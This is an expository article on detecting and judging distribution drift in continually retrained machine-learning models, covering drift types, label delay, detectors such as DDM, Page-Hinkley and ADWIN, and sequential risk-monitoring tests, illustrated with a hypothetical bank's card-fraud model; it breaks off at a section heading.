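# Telling benign drift from dangerous drift in continually deployed AI systems

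## What drift is and what an overseer must decide

A machine-learning model learns a relation between inputs and outputs from past examples and then applies it to new cases. For example, a bank's model scores card purchases for fraud, and a streaming service's model predicts which subscribers will leave. After training, the world keeps changing. Customers pick up new habits, sensors wear out, and software upstream of the model breaks. Such change is called drift. Much of it is harmless. An overseer can correct for some of it by retraining the model on newer data, but some makes it unsafe to keep using the model or to let it retrain automatically. The overseer is the person, team or automated monitor that watches a deployed system and can change or stop it.

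*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) describes a three-step loop for systems that keep learning while in use. First, the model makes a prediction. When the true outcome arrives some time later, the system can compute how wrong the prediction was. The system may then use the example to update the model for later predictions. New cases often arrive before the outcomes of earlier ones, so the steps for different cases overlap.

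In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe such a loop, modelled on the one their industrial partner runs. Fixed rules block the crudest frauds at once. A classifier scores the purchases that get through, and investigators phone the holders of the few cards that look riskiest. The investigators' findings become labels (known correct outputs), and the system retrains the classifier at the end of the day. Labels for nearly all other purchases come later. If the cardholder hasn't disputed a purchase after a certain time (a month, say), the system labels it genuine and trains on it.

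### Kinds of drift

Write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the correct output. Drift is a change over time in their joint distribution $P(X,Y)$, which is how often each combination of input and correct output occurs. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, split that distribution in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

The kinds of drift differ in which factor changes. Gama and colleagues illustrate them with a reader who is looking for a new flat and wants software to pick out relevant articles from a stream of property news.

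- Virtual drift, or covariate shift, is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same: the site gets a new editor and the writing style changes, but articles about homes are still the relevant ones.
- Real drift is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$: the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, so articles about holiday homes become relevant.
- Label shift is a change in $P(Y)$ while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same: a crisis brings more articles about homes and fewer about holiday homes.

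These kinds overlap because a change in any one of the four factors forces a change in at least one other, as Bayram and colleagues point out. Label shift, for example, usually changes $P(Y\mid X)$ too. If fraud doubles but fraudulent purchases look the same as before, a purchase that had a 1% chance of being fraudulent now has a chance of about 2%. The names overlap as well. Real drift is also called "concept shift" and "conditional shift", and Gama and colleagues list several incompatible uses of "virtual drift". For language models and agents, "drift" also covers a change in the system's own behaviour.

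Drift also differs in how it unfolds over time. Sudden drift happens all at once, as when a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration. Incremental drift happens in small steps, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old and the new alternate while the new becomes more common, as when someone reading about property turns to holiday homes but keeps going back to flats for a while. Recurring drift returns to an earlier state, as fashions do. A single unusual record is an outlier and doesn't count as drift.

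Whether seasonal change counts as drift is disputed. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Žliobaitė (2010) excludes seasons whose dates are known for certain but includes uncertain ones, such as the summer peak in ice-cream sales, whose start depends on the weather. The $P(X,Y)$ definition counts both as recurring drift. This is more useful for an overseer, because an alarm that compares December with October will fire even if the seasonal change was expected.

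### Risk, tolerance and label delay

Whether a drift matters depends on what it does to the model's risk, its expected loss on current data:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model and the loss $\ell$ measures how bad a given mistake is. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. That is a poor choice for fraud detection, because where one purchase in a thousand is fraudulent, a model that passes everything has an error rate of only 0.1% but catches no fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead measure what share of the alerts are real frauds, counting only as many alerts as the investigators have time to check. An overseer has to choose the loss first, because it determines what counts as harm.

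The next choice is the tolerance, the rise in risk that the overseer will put up with. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, want a warning only when

$$R_{\text{now}}(f) > R_{\text{before}}(f) + \varepsilon$$

where $R_{\text{before}}$ is the risk on data like the training data and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, fixed in advance. It might be ten percentage points of accuracy. It could equally be a proportional rise, or a floor such as 80% accuracy. Statistics can't supply the number, which depends on what mistakes cost, and a hospital and a music service should not expect to arrive at the same one.

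Estimating $R_{\text{now}}$ directly requires labels, which arrive late. Label delay is the time between making a prediction and learning whether it was right. On one working card-fraud system, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, found that 1% of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, with most of the rest blocked within a week to ten days. Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) at Mastercard, in *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, give a much longer delay of one to six months, which they call a "blind period". The first study measures the time until someone blocks a card, while the second allows time for investigations, disputes and chargebacks. Labels are delayed outside banking too, since checking a diagnosis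 means waiting for laboratory results and checking a forecast means waiting until the date it predicts.

If labels are only late, the overseer can still measure accurately how the model performed in the past. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this from a worse case, in which the model's decisions affect which labels arrive at all. For example, a bank that declines a purchase may never learn whether it was genuine, so an error rate computed from the purchases it allowed is biased as well as out of date.

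### Three questions that one word runs together

Someone who asks whether a system has drifted may want to know whether something has changed, whether the change is harmful, or whether retraining would fix it. The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others.

Large changes in the input data can be harmless. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pretrained models for tabular data, reports four real datasets, including hospital readmissions and credit defaults, on which five standard shift detectors each separated old records from new with a score of at least 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the models' loss of accuracy stayed below the study's harm threshold of 4.84 percentage points. Accuracy falls only if a larger share of cases lands where the model makes mistakes, so records can change without lowering accuracy if they stay among the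 cases it gets right. However, the threshold depends on the sample size and the chosen confidence level. It marks a loss that the test could confirm, and a hospital might well object to a smaller one.

Harm can also come without any visible change in the inputs. When the property reader buys a home, the software starts recommending the wrong articles, although the incoming articles look the same as they did the day before.

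Virtual drift is harder to classify because it can raise the risk even when the relation between inputs and outputs holds steady. This happens when the inputs move into a region where the model never learned that relation well. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (Aguiar, Krawczyk and Cano, 2022) understates this danger. It treats virtual drift as harmless to the model and worth detecting mainly because it sets off false alarms (alarms raised when nothing that matters has changed) and needless retraining.

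*On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) shows that a fixed model's loss can change while the best available model stays the same, and that the reverse can also happen. Suppose a model errs 5% of the time, which is the best achievable rate, and outcomes then become noisier until the best achievable rate is 10%. The model's error has doubled, but retraining on any amount of new data would only produce the same model. In other cases retraining would work, but a simpler fix is enough. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) starts from the idea that a moderate shift may distort only a model's stated probabilities, which a simple recalibration corrects, while a severe one may spoil its ranking of cases and call for retraining.

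Drift is harmful if it raises the risk beyond the tolerance. It is benign if it leaves the risk within the tolerance or if routine retraining on trustworthy data can repair it. It is dangerous if continuing to serve the model, or retraining it automatically, may do serious harm. Harmful drift can therefore still be benign if routine retraining will repair it. Podkopaev and Ramdas use "benign" more narrowly, only for shifts that lower the risk or raise it insignificantly. Drift can also be dangerous while the measured risk looks acceptable, if the next automatic retraining would build a fault into the model. Some harmful drift is neither benign nor dangerous. For example, if outcomes become noisier and little is at stake, the overseer may have to accept a worse model.

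An overseer can respond to an alarm in six ways, singly or together. Doing nothing leaves the model in service and its update schedule unchanged. Watching more closely means checking more often and paying for faster labels on a sample of cases. Retraining fits the model again on data that include the new conditions. Rolling back restores an earlier version of the model, which helps when a recent update caused the damage. Falling back replaces the model's decisions with a safer mode, such as a simple rule or declining to decide. Asking a human means having a person decide either individual cases or what to do with the whole system.

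### Four alarms at one bank

A hypothetical bank has a card-fraud model that retrains every night. Each morning, a monitor compares the past week's purchase amounts with those in the training data and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ by more than a set limit. In one year, it raises four alarms.

The first alarm comes in December, when people buy more things and more expensive ones. Similar calendar effects are easy to find in real card data. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) took 92 days of Belgian in-shop purchases and trained a classifier on each pair of days to tell which day a purchase came from. The days fell into four groups that almost exactly matched working days, Saturdays, Sundays with public holidays, and school holidays. Adding a day's group to a fraud model's inputs improved its score only slightly,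 from 0.199 to 0.204 out of a possible 1. This is indirect evidence that the shift did little harm, and it comes from a model with weak inputs. In the imagined bank, the fraud model performs as well in December as it did in October, so the right response is to do nothing and confirm the error rate when the labels come in.

The second alarm follows the launch of a student card. Students make many small purchases, late at night and often abroad. The model takes the cardholder's age as an input, but its training data included very few people under twenty, so it flags many genuine purchases. This is harmful virtual drift, and retraining repairs it. The bank should have investigators check a sample of the students' purchases to get labels quickly, then retrain the model once it has enough. Until then, a person should review flagged purchases before anyone blocks a student's card.

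On the third occasion, one payment processor has begun to report amounts in cents where the bank expects euros, so a €40 purchase is recorded as 4,000, although customers are behaving as before. *deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines*, a paper on an Amazon data-checking tool, lists accidental changes of scale among the hard-to-detect faults that alter a model's predictions. Retraining on the faulty data makes the problem worse. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) gives the example of a Facebook release with broken audio, where a ranking model retrained on the muted data becomes corrupted and then goes wrong again once engineers fix the sound. The bank should stop the nightly retraining and repair the feed. Until the feed is repaired, it should assess that processor's purchases with rules that ignore the amount. If the model has already trained on the bad records,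 the bank should also roll back to the last version trained without them.

Fraudsters caused the fourth alarm. They found that the model rarely flags purchases under €20 and split their thefts into thousands of small ones. Fraud detection, as *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes, faces adversarial drift in the fraudulent class, and until labels arrive, a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ is detectable only if $P(X)$ also changes. Here the volume of small purchases set off the alarm, but thieves who imitated ordinary shopping more closely would have gone undetected. Automatic retraining is again the wrong response, this time because the bank files undisputed purchases as genuine. Many cardholders will overlook a €15 charge, and each overlooked charge becomes a training example that makes the model less likely to flag similar ones. Before anyone retrains the model, investigators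 should take over, write blocking rules for the new pattern and label a sample of small purchases by hand.

All four alarms show only that the amounts have changed. The distance between two distributions doesn't show whether the change falls where the model errs, or what caused it. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give an example from a music-streaming service, where users' recorded activity drops either because they listen less or because a failed join between two tables has filled the column with zeros. Listeners who have lost interest are more likely to cancel, but those with false zeros are no more likely to cancel than before. The size of an alarm also doesn't show how much the change harms the model. Leest and colleagues note that losing a whole group of columns may hardly affect a model, while a short lag in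 one other input may badly damage it.

An alarm on the error rate would not have gone off in December, which is an improvement, but it can't work until labels arrive. It would then go off for both the students and the currency fault, even though the bank should retrain the model only for the students. It might never go off for the fraudsters, because the bank records each undisputed theft as a correct prediction.

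## Detecting a rise in error from labelled outcomes

A model's measured error rate varies even when nothing has changed. A model that is wrong 5% of the time makes five mistakes per hundred predictions on average, but in about one of every eight batches of a hundred it makes eight or more. A monitor therefore needs a rule for telling a lasting rise in error from chance variation. Researchers in stream mining, the study of learning from data that keep arriving, have produced dozens of such rules. Bayram and colleagues count them as the largest group of drift detectors.

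Each detector receives a sequence with a 1 for every wrong prediction and a 0 for every right one. It does not receive the inputs. The system can add an entry to the sequence only when a label arrives.

### DDM

A simple and much-copied rule is the drift detection method, or DDM, which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in 2004 in *Learning with Drift Detection*. After $n$ labelled examples, let $p$ be the share the model got wrong. If the mistakes are independent and the true error rate is constant, $p$ scatters around that rate with standard deviation

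$$s = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

DDM stores the values of $p$ and $s$ from the moment when $p+s$ was lowest, as $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$. After every example it makes two checks:

$$\text{warning: } p+s \ge p_{\min}+2s_{\min} \qquad\qquad \text{alarm: } p+s \ge p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$$

DDM assumes that a learner's error on stable data will fall or hold steady, so a clear rise suggests that the data have changed. From the warning onwards, the system stores incoming examples. If the error falls again, DDM treats the warning as false. If the error reaches the alarm line, the system discards the model, trains a new one on the stored examples and restarts its error count.

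Suppose a model has been wrong on 5% of 1,000 examples when its error jumps to 20%. Then $s_{\min}=\sqrt{0.05\times0.95/1000}\approx0.0069$, which puts the alarm line at 7.07%. If mistakes arrive at exactly their expected rate, the running error after $m$ more examples is

$$p=\frac{50+0.2m}{1000+m}$$

At $m=98$, $p$ is 6.34% and $s$ is 0.74%, so their sum just crosses the alarm line. With 10,000 past examples instead of 1,000, the alarm line is lower, at 5.65%, but DDM needs 296 new examples to reach it instead of 98. Real delays will vary around these figures.

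A long history lowers the line because $s$ shrinks with the square root of $n$. But it also dilutes every new mistake, because $p$ averages over everything since the last reset, and this effect grows with $n$ itself. Ten times the history brings the line about three times closer and makes each mistake count a tenth as much, so the alarm takes about three times as long. While $m$ is small compared with $n$, the delay is roughly

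$$m\approx\frac{2\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)\,n}}{p_1-p_0}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the error rates before and after the jump. A model with a million past examples would need about 2,900 more. Small rises are slow to show up too: a jump from 5% to only 7%, after 10,000 examples, also takes about 2,900. MOA's *Dealing with Change*, a textbook chapter that accompanies a stream-mining toolkit, names this slowness as DDM's drawback. A later variant, RDDM, discards old examples to reduce it.

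A quick alarm leaves few examples for training the replacement model. In the 1,000-example case, the warning comes after 47 examples and the alarm after 98, so the replacement trains on the fifty or so in between. If those examples were card purchases, they would probably include no fraud.

Gama and colleagues describe the two lines as 95% and 99% confidence levels. Those figures apply to a single check, but DDM checks after every example, so over a long stream the chance of at least one false alarm is much higher than 1%. DDM never raised an alarm on census records from a single point in time, where there should be no drift, which is encouraging but comes from only one dataset.

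### Page-Hinkley and ADWIN

The Page-Hinkley test, which goes back to a 1954 paper by the statistician Ewan Page, adds up how far each new error lies above the average:

$$S_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(x_t-\bar{x}_t-\delta\right),\qquad \text{alarm when } S_T-\min_{t\le T}S_t>\lambda$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, $\bar{x}_t$ is the average up to that point, $\delta$ is an allowance for rises too small to matter, and $\lambda$ is the alarm threshold. While the error rate is steady, each example lowers the sum by $\delta$ on average, so the sum keeps reaching new minimums and the difference between the sum and its minimum stays near zero. If the error rate rises by more than $\delta$, the sum climbs.

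Page-Hinkley is a variant of CUSUM, for which MOA suggests an allowance of half the change one wants to catch. An overseer who wants to catch rises of ten points might therefore set $\delta=0.05$. If the error jumps from 5% to 20%, each example then adds about $0.20-0.05-0.05=0.10$ to the test statistic, and a threshold of $\lambda=10$ gives an alarm after roughly 100 examples. A lasting rise of four points would add nothing on average, so $\delta$ works as a crude tolerance.

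ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids choosing in advance how far back to look. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, keep a window of recent errors that grows while the error is stable and shrinks when it changes. ADWIN considers the ways of splitting the window into an older part with $n_0$ entries and a newer part with $n_1$. It drops the older part if the average errors $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ differ too much:

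$$|\mu_0-\mu_1|>\sqrt{\frac{1}{2h}\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\alpha}},\qquad h=\frac{1}{1/n_0+1/n_1}$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how readily ADWIN cuts the window. The threshold for a cut is high when either part of the window is short, so a handful of mistakes can't trigger one, and it falls as both parts grow. Because the rule uses the absolute difference in error between the parts, ADWIN also cuts when the error falls, so an overseer has to check the direction of the change before treating a cut as a sign of rising error.

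The same jump from 5% to 20% gives these delays, again with mistakes arriving at their expected rates:

| Detector and settings | Examples to alarm after 1,000 past examples | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | 98 | 296 |
| Page-Hinkley, $\delta=0.05$, $\lambda=10$ | about 110 | about 100 |
| ADWIN, $\alpha=0.01$ | about 420 | about 350 |

The rows can't be used to rank the detectors, because the settings give them different false alarm rates. But only DDM takes longer to detect a rise in error as its history grows, while a longer history gives the other two a steadier baseline. ADWIN's figures are high because the formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any finite sample but is loose. MOA notes that tests built on this inequality give few false alarms and long delays. Common implementations use a tighter bound that accounts for the variance of the errors.

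### Measuring delay and false alarms

Raising a detector's alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. The mean time between false alarms is the average gap between alarms when nothing has changed, and the mean time to detection is the average number of examples between a drift and its alarm. A report needs to include the missed detection rate, the share of drifts that never produce an alarm, alongside both figures, because the mean time to detection covers only the drifts that the detector caught.

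These figures depend heavily on the model whose errors the detector receives. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran three detectors on one artificial stream with gradual drifts and changed only the learner. They scored each detector with a common summary, the mean time ratio:

$$\text{MTR}=\frac{\text{mean time between false alarms}}{\text{mean time to detection}}\times(1-\text{missed detection rate})$$

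With naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, DDM had the best score, 29.6 against 14.2 for CUSUM and 10.4 for ADWIN. With a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, DDM's score fell to 1.1 and CUSUM led with 40.4. DDM's false alarms rose from one in about 238,000 examples to one in about 1,400. Testing with only one of these learners would therefore give a misleading picture of how DDM performs in general.

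The summary score can rank a detector first even when it misses most drifts. DDM's winning run with naive Bayes missed about 70% of them, but its very rare false alarms offset the misses in the ratio. With an adaptive version of the tree, which replaces branches that stop working, DDM had the shortest delay of the three detectors, 358 examples, but missed about 80% of the drifts. One likely reason is that a learner that repairs itself leaves a smaller rise in error to detect. The ratio is also undefined for a detector with fewer than two false alarms, so a perfect detector would get no score.

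Iovine and colleagues give every detector the errors of the same deliberately simple model, so that differences between learners don't affect the comparison. The model divides the input space into a grid, counts the classes in each cell over a fixed number of recent examples, and predicts the most common class in that cell. This makes the comparison fairer, but an overseer still has to test the chosen detector on the errors of the deployed model.

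### What counts as a detection

Benchmarks also differ in which alarms they count as correct. Iovine and colleagues accept an alarm only within a fixed number of examples after a drift starts. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) accepts alarms from the start of the drift until a set delay after it is complete. Suppose a gradual drift lasts 5,000 examples, the allowed delay is 1,000, and the detector raises one alarm, 3,000 examples after the start. Cerqueira and colleagues would count this as a correct detection, but Iovine and colleagues would count it as a false alarm and the drift as missed.

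The longer window suits an overseer who would find a warning useful at any point during a slow change, but it can push one of Cerqueira and colleagues' own measures outside its expected range. They divide the delay by the allowed delay and expect a result between 0 and 1. Because they count the delay from the start of the drift but the allowed delay from its end, the alarm in this example would score 3.

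Papers also disagree about how to count repeated alarms. If a detector fires four times during one drift and once when there is no drift, Cerqueira and colleagues' precision measure counts all four alarms during the drift as correct, which gives a precision of 80%. Iovine and colleagues ignore the three repeats, leaving one correct alarm and one false one, or 50%. Some older benchmarks count the repeats as false, which gives 20%. Ignoring repeats seems most sensible, because an overseer who has already begun to investigate loses little from a repeat, unless each alarm automatically triggers retraining.

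Choices like these can change how well a detector appears to perform. Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled the data to remove any existing drift, then inserted their own, for example by swapping the labels of a class. Even with tuning, Page-Hinkley came near the bottom, with average ranks between 9.7 and 13.1 depending on the type of drift. Iovine and colleagues left all detectors at their default settings and found that Page-Hinkley was slow but raised few false alarms, and that its overall score was competitive. The two studies differ in data, learner, tuning and scoring, so it is not yet clear which difference explains the conflict. Both found gradual drift harder to detect than sudden drift. SEED, which compares short-term with longer-term error, did best overall in Cerqueira and colleagues' tests, and Iovine and colleagues found it fast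 but rather prone to false alarms.

Other studies judge a detector by how well the model performs when it retrains after each alarm, without measuring the timing of the alarms. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) did this for 15 methods. On streams with sudden drift, all six of its window-based detectors had the same average score with naive Bayes, 0.55 where guessing would score 0.5, so the score is little help in judging any of them.

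Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, tested classification accuracy as a measure of drift detection with a fake detector that raised alarms at random. Across 500 artificial streams, higher accuracy went with fewer missed drifts but also with more false alarms, because extra retraining tended to help the model whether or not anything had changed. Accuracy after retraining is therefore a poor guide to whether an alarm was true, which is a separate question from whether acting on it improves the model.

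### What an alarm proves

An alarm is evidence that the error sequence has changed, but the strength of that evidence depends on the assumption that mistakes are independent. According to MOA, this assumption is often plainly false, because one fault in a system tends to set off a burst of related faults. If a thief makes ten purchases with one stolen card and the model misses them all, the detector counts ten separate mistakes, although they all stem from the same theft.

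The alarm doesn't identify the cause. The bank's error could rise because of new customers or a faulty feed, but also because investigators have adopted a stricter definition of fraud or a software fault has matched labels to the wrong purchases. In the last case, the model may be working as well as before.

The alarm also doesn't show that the rise matters. After a million examples, DDM's alarm line is only 0.065 percentage points above a minimum error rate of 5%. If the error rate rose permanently to 5.1%, DDM would raise an alarm after about another million examples, but many overseers would not care about a rise that small. To decide whether a rise is more than they can accept, they need to test it against a stated tolerance.

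The absence of an alarm is weak evidence too, because an average can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose students make 1% of purchases and the model's error on them rises from 5% to 50%. The overall error rises only from 5% to 5.45%. After 10,000 past examples, DDM's alarm threshold is 5.65%, so this rise would not be enough to trigger it, however long it lasted. To detect such harm, a bank has to run a separate detector on each group and expect more false alarms in total.

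### How label delay adds to detection delay

Cerqueira and colleagues assume that every label arrives straight after the prediction, and they list this among their study's limitations. In a deployed system the detector can't begin to respond until the first labels from after the drift come in. If every label takes time $L$, and $r$ labels arrive per day, the time from drift to alarm is

$$T=L+\frac{m}{r}$$

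where $m$ is the number of examples the detector needs. Say a small bank scores 1,000 purchases a day and learns the outcome of each after 30 days. With DDM's 98 examples, the alarm comes after 30.1 days. With 296, it comes after 30.3. By then the model has scored about 30,000 purchases at an error of 20% instead of 5%, which makes 4,500 extra mistakes, and no choice of detector would have prevented more than a few of them. Getting labels sooner for even a small random sample would help far more.

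Rare outcomes also lengthen the second term. Since the plain error rate is a poor measure of how well the model catches fraud, the bank might watch only the share of frauds that the model misses. If one purchase in a thousand is fraudulent, a bank with 1,000 purchases a day sees one fraud a day. A detector that needs 98 examples will then take 98 days on top of the 30.

If labels take more than two weeks to arrive, a two-week drift would end before it could trigger an alarm. DDM would then train the replacement model on data from conditions that no longer hold.

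Labels that arrive at different speeds can also change the measured error when the model's performance hasn't changed. In Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' fraud system, investigators' labels arrive weeks before most others, and the model's error on the risky purchases they check probably differs from its error on the rest. If the bank combines all the labels in order of arrival and then hires more investigators, their labels make up a larger share of the sequence, which shifts the measured error. The bank can avoid this by running one detector on the investigators' labels and another on the late ones.

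## Testing whether a shift does more harm than is tolerable

An overseer who has set a tolerance needs a test that, unlike DDM, raises an alarm only once the labels show a larger rise than that. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed one. Its null hypothesis, which stands until the data contradict it, is that the shift is tolerable:

$$H_0: R_{\text{now}} \le R_{\text{before}}+\varepsilon \qquad\qquad H_1: R_{\text{now}} > R_{\text{before}}+\varepsilon$$

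The overseer knows neither risk exactly, so the test uses a cautious bound for each. Before release, the overseer measures the model's loss on labelled examples held out from training and computes an upper bound $U$ on $R_{\text{before}}$. Once the model is in use, every new label updates a lower bound $L_t$ on $R_{\text{now}}$. The test raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U+\varepsilon$$

If the shift is tolerable, the monitor can raise an alarm only if at least one of the bounds is wrong. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. The guarantee requires independent examples and a loss with a fixed minimum and maximum, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. It doesn't depend on what kind of drift occurs.

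This caution makes the test slower to react. If a model was wrong on 5% of 1,000 held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 4.3 percentage points, so $U$ is 9.3%. With a tolerance of five points, the lower bound on the current error must exceed 14.3%, although the overseer intended a limit of 10%. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, bounds that account for the variance of the losses had a margin of about 2.5 points for 1,000 examples. An overseer who sets a fixed limit, such as 10% error, doesn't need $U$.

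### Why repeated looks need a different bound

An ordinary 95% confidence bound is valid for a sample size chosen in advance, but a monitor computes a new bound after every label, and each one is another chance for a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) measured this problem in simulated surveys with no true effect. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated after every ten respondents from the 100th to the 2,500th, gave at least one false positive in about 35% of the simulations. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), which discusses online experiments, notes that the probability of a false positive can reach 100% with unlimited data.

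One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the looks, for example half to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this with a look after every 25 examples and found that the bound stopped getting tighter as data accumulated. In their example, where the true average is 0.6, the margin levels off at more than 11 percentage points. Shares that shrink more slowly do better, but they still waste data because they don't account for the overlap between successive looks, such as the 39th and 40th, which use almost the same examples.

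Podkopaev and Ramdas instead take $L_t$ from a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, built so that the chance of at least one missing the true value is no more than, say, 5%.

One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets that the error rate is above some value $m$. The gambler starts with €1 and after $t$ labels has

$$K_t(m)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(z_i-m)\bigr)$$

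where $z_i$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_i$ is the stake, which the gambler must choose before seeing $z_i$. Let $m$ be 10% and the stake $10/9$. Each mistake then doubles the gambler's money, and each right answer costs a ninth of it. If the true error rate is 10%, the bets are fair, because $0.1\times2+0.9\times\tfrac{8}{9}=1$. If it is lower, they lose money on average.

Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, implies that if the true error rate is 10% or less, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches €20 is at most one in 20. So if it does reach €20, the overseer can reject an error rate of 10% or less at the 5% level, no matter how many times anyone has checked the data. When the true rate is 20%, the money grows by about 4.5% per label and reaches €20 after roughly 68 labels. To obtain $L_t$, the monitor runs this bet for many values of $m$ and takes the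 lowest one at which the gambler has not yet reached €20.

Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. When *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* reanalysed a survey about asylum seekers, ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of 27 effects, while confidence sequences excluded it for 20.

### How the test performed

Podkopaev and Ramdas first used simulated data with two overlapping classes, so they could calculate the true rise in error. They set a tolerance of five points, supplied up to 2,000 shifted examples in batches of 50, and ran each setting 250 times. More harmful shifts set off alarms more often and with fewer labels.

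They then trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones, with a tolerance of ten points and 50 runs per distortion. The distortions included blurring the digits and drawing a zigzag across them, but only moving the digits within the image was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. In a second experiment, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the test checked how often the set left out the right one. Of three levels of added fog, only the thickest consistently led to an alarm at a tolerance of five points. The test separated harmful shifts from harmless ones in these experiments, but the shifts were artificial and the correct labels arrived immediately.

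In another of their simulations, the test raised an alarm that ordinary retraining would not resolve. A straight line separated the two classes well in the training data. After the shift, one class surrounded the other, although the rule linking inputs to labels had not changed. The test detected the rise in error after a small number of labels. But no straight line can separate a ring from its centre, so the overseer would need a different type of model.

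### Harm that begins late

When conditions keep changing, there is no single current risk to estimate. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test the running risk, the average since monitoring began, but a long good record can keep this average low even after harm has increased. Suppose a model errs on 5% of its first 10,000 predictions and 20% of those that follow. If the tolerance is five percentage points, the running risk reaches the 10% limit only after another 5,000 predictions, and the alarm comes later still. DDM would raise an alarm about 300 predictions after the change.

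*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests the risk at each moment, instead of the average risk, against a fixed limit. But a long run of good results can still delay the alarm if the gambler loses money during it. With the stakes above and an error rate of 5%, the gambler would have less than a tenth of a cent left after 100 labels. The stakes therefore have to adapt to past results, or the test has to restart.

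Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a version that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of them rejects the null hypothesis. This version reacts to recent harm, but its guarantee is weaker because unlimited restarts will eventually produce a false alarm. The overseer can control only the average time until that happens.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) compares a confidence sequence that runs forwards from the start of monitoring with one that runs backwards from the latest example. If nothing has changed, both should contain the same true value, so the method declares a change when they no longer overlap. The stretches of data whose intervals don't overlap also show roughly when the change happened. An improvement would separate the sequences too, so an overseer concerned with harm should require the recent interval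 to lie above the older one by more than the tolerance.

If each sequence has an error probability of $\alpha$, the method guarantees an average of at least $1/(2\alpha)$ examples before a false alarm. An $\alpha$ of one in a thousand guarantees an average of only 500 examples, or half a day at a bank that labels 1,000 purchases a day. To guarantee an average of a year, the bank would need an $\alpha$ of about one in 730,000. The method also needs enough data from before the change. If a model's performance drops on its second prediction, the forward sequence has almost nothing to compare with.

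### Weighted conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale is another betting scheme, but it tests whether the data's distribution has changed at all, rather than whether harm exceeds a tolerance. For each new labelled case, it computes the share of earlier cases on which the model's error was larger. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a gambler who bets otherwise is unlikely to win much. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that large winnings show only that something has changed. In their simulations, winnings looked similar under slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift.

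*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this objection by weighting the earlier cases so that their inputs resemble the current ones. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, for example, the young adults among its earlier patients count for more. The gambler profits only if the model's misses still look unusual after the weighting, which points either to a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ or to patients unlike any in the earlier data. A second gambler, who sees only the inputs, helps to tell these apart. If only the first gambler profits, $P(Y\mid X)$ has probably changed. If both profit, the method attributes the misses to the inputs, which would be misleading if $P(Y\mid X)$ had changed as well.

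In Prinster and colleagues' experiments on three real datasets, the method detected harmful changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ after an average of 116, 190 and 173 labelled examples. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, with a tolerance of zero and the same 1% limit on false alarms, needed 537, 603 and 803. This is a fair comparison of speed, but the faster method can also raise an alarm over a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ that does little harm or even helps. It is therefore more useful for prompting an investigation than for deciding whether harm has passed a limit.

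### Making a few labels go further

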